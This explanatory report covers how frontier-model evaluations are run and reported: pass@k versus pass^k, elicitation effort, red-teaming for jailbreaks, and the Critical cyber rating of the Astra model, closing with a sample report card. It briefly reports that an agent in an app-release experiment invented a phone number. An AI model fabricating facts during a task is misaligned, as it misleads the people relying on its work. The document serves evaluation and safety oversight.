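Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain (9²). In October, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, so the true rate could be below or above the doubling threshold. METR's baseline may also differ from the one Anthropic would use, so the estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

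These policies mostly leave out everyday unreliability because they are meant to prevent much larger harms. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that keeps sending customers the wrong refund would be a bad product, but the harm would fall far below that level.

Reliability matters more when a company argues that a capable model won't cause severe harm on its own. OpenAI lists several claims it could make, including that the model "consistently understands and follows" instructions and that it applies human values in new settings. Testing these claims means looking for exceptions across many conditions. OpenAI could also claim that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, but a few failures aren't enough to show this. Testers must first have tried hard to make the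 model succeed.

### Which results decided Astra's safety rating?

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave a model the framework's Critical rating for cybersecurity for the first time.

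The rating depends on what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". OpenAI believes that under those conditions the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The framework requires this kind of best-case finding. Other published results on Astra measure different things.

| Result | Kind of evidence | Bearing on the Critical rating |
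|---|---|---|
| Astra finds and exploits unknown flaws with the right tools and access (OpenAI) | Elicited best case | Decided it |
| GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy test in all 11 runs that finished | Success rate, leaving out unfinished runs | Supports it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs with its cyber safeguards off | Success rate per attempt without safeguards | Supports a similar rating for the later model |
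| GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's rubrics | Average quality of work | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of the answers wrong in Humanity's First Exam | Failure rate on a single attempt | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra got 92.4% on the exam's strictest measure | Every-time score | None |

The table also shows why reports should give the exact model version. A reader who remembers only "Astra" might combine results from two different models. The later results can't have influenced the September rating.

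The best case set how strong Astra's safeguards had to be, but it couldn't show that they worked. The framework requires a separate safeguards report on how effective each safeguard is and how much risk remains. The most useful number for a release decision is therefore the rate at which determined attackers get past the safeguards, and none of the results in the table measures that.

In version 3.4 of its safety policy, Anthropic plans to improve its internal red-teaming until its staff find potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. If it succeeds, its testers' failure to find a jailbreak will be much better evidence about what outside attackers can do.

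### VERSIO-AI and the rules for open-world tests

The audit that found academic papers testing outdated models also led Gringras and Salahshoor to propose VERSIO-AI v1.2, a 13-item reporting checklist that covers model versions and how researchers elicited the results. Medical researchers already have checklists for clinical trials and prediction models that involve AI, but Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none applies to the most common kind of study, in which researchers test an off-the-shelf language model on a practical task.

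They want journal editors and reviewers to enforce the checklist, and funders to make it a condition of grants. They have also released a web tool that lets a reader enter a paper's identifier and see how far behind its models were. The checklist can't reveal settings that researchers leave out, or show whether a better setup would have changed the result. But a reader who knows that researchers ran a small model without tools or reasoning is much less likely to conclude from its failure that AI in general can't do the task.

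Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations like their iPhone app experiment:

- Specify what the test measures. They wanted to know whether an agent could handle a whole release, and not just write code.
- Document every intervention, so that readers can tell how much the agent did alone.
- Analyse the logs and release them. The result alone would not have revealed that the agent had invented a phone number.
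- Monitor the run as it happens, so that people can deal with obstacles unrelated to the test.
- Do dry runs to find faults in the setup.
- Report the cost, which has ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars in published tests.

Many people need to read the logs, because the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens and any single analysis will miss something. Even a well-documented test may be impossible to repeat fairly a year later, because by then an agent can find more help online.

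### Reporting pass@k and pass^k together

Kapoor and colleagues also recommend reporting success per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, alongside a best-case result. These measures show how much effort a success takes, but pass@k alone can't show how often a user's request would fail.

The Future of Life Institute found pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, among the figures that companies reported for tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 83% and its chance of succeeding on all five attempts (pass^5) is 0.2%.

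Reporting both requires no extra runs, since evaluators calculate them from the same successes and failures. Publishing how many tasks the model solved on every run, on some runs, and on none would be even better. With the exact counts, readers can calculate either measure for any number of attempts up to the number the evaluator made.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Repeated runs can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of the app experiment at about $1,000 and the cost of an Anthropic compiler-building experiment at about $20,000, so ten runs of each would cost about $10,000 and $200,000. They accept that open-world tests can't be repeated hundreds of times. For those tests, it seems reasonable to publish a single run and label it as one. Cost is a weaker reason not to repeat shorter tests. At $168 for a typical successful run, 12 attempts at Zero Energy cost about $2,000,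 although building the test took five months.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some details secret. Publishing a biological test might help someone build a weapon, and published questions can leak into training data. In version 3.4 of its safety policy, Anthropic lists public safety, intellectual property, legal duties and privacy among its grounds for redacting a risk report. It promises to say when it has redacted something and to try to explain why briefly.

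Most of the information evaluators need is less sensitive than the prompts. A company can reveal that it made ten attempts with a budget of five million tokens without publishing the prompts, and it can share anything it withholds with outside reviewers. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from properly judging the report's conclusions. Anthropic largely decides whether those conditions apply, though the trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

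Developers have been disclosing less in general. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a developer transparency index whose average score fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases. Independent reporting standards can't fix that, because researchers can't report settings that the developer hides from them.

Independent researchers might reasonably complain that new standards add to their work while companies keep the best access to models. One checklist for medical studies of language models already has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Gringras and Salahshoor designed VERSIO-AI as a small addition to such checklists, and they want funders to provide access to models as well as demand disclosure. Kapoor and colleagues ask developers for access before release and for legal protection when safety testing would otherwise break the developers' terms of service.

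How much a researcher has to report can also depend on the claim. A student who reports that one cheap model failed ten questions needs to describe the model and the test. Someone who concludes that AI can't do the job should also have to show a serious attempt at elicitation. Researchers should be able to write "unknown" for a setting they can't find out, such as a hosting company's hidden limit on answer length.

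### A report that both kinds of evaluator could use

The one-page report below describes an imaginary test of whether a model can break into computer servers. It contains no attack instructions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model X, version of 2 November 2026, with cyber safeguards off |
| Settings | High reasoning, temperature 1, command line, web search, five million tokens per run |
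| Effort spent | Two engineers for three weeks, who chose the best of four scaffolds on 20 separate practice tasks; no fine-tuning |
| Attempts | Ten per task, two with each of five wordings; 20 tasks solved every time, 10 solved five times, 5 solved once and 15 never |
| Selection of items | 50 tasks drawn at random from 400, without regard to whether models passed or failed them |
| Grader | A program checks whether the model retrieved a marked file; a person checked 60 runs and found one error |
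| Best-case score | 70% of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
| Every-time score | 40% of tasks solved on all ten attempts |
| Threat concerned | A criminal who has got past the safeguards, can tell when an attack works and can retry cheaply |

Someone assessing this threat would start with the 70% figure. A company that wants to use the same model, unsupervised, to test its own servers would pay more attention to the 40% figure. Either can calculate from the counts that the average success rate is 51%, and that five attempts chosen at random from the ten would include at least one success on about 65% of the tasks.

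Ten attempts per task leave the model's true success rates uncertain. After ten failures, the true rate on a task could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, so a criminal who keeps trying might solve some of the 15 tasks that the model never solved. After ten successes, it could be as low as 74%, so the company can't assume that the model will always solve the 20 tasks it solved every time. And because the engineers did no fine-tuning, the 70% doesn't cover what the model could do if someone stole the weights and trained it further.
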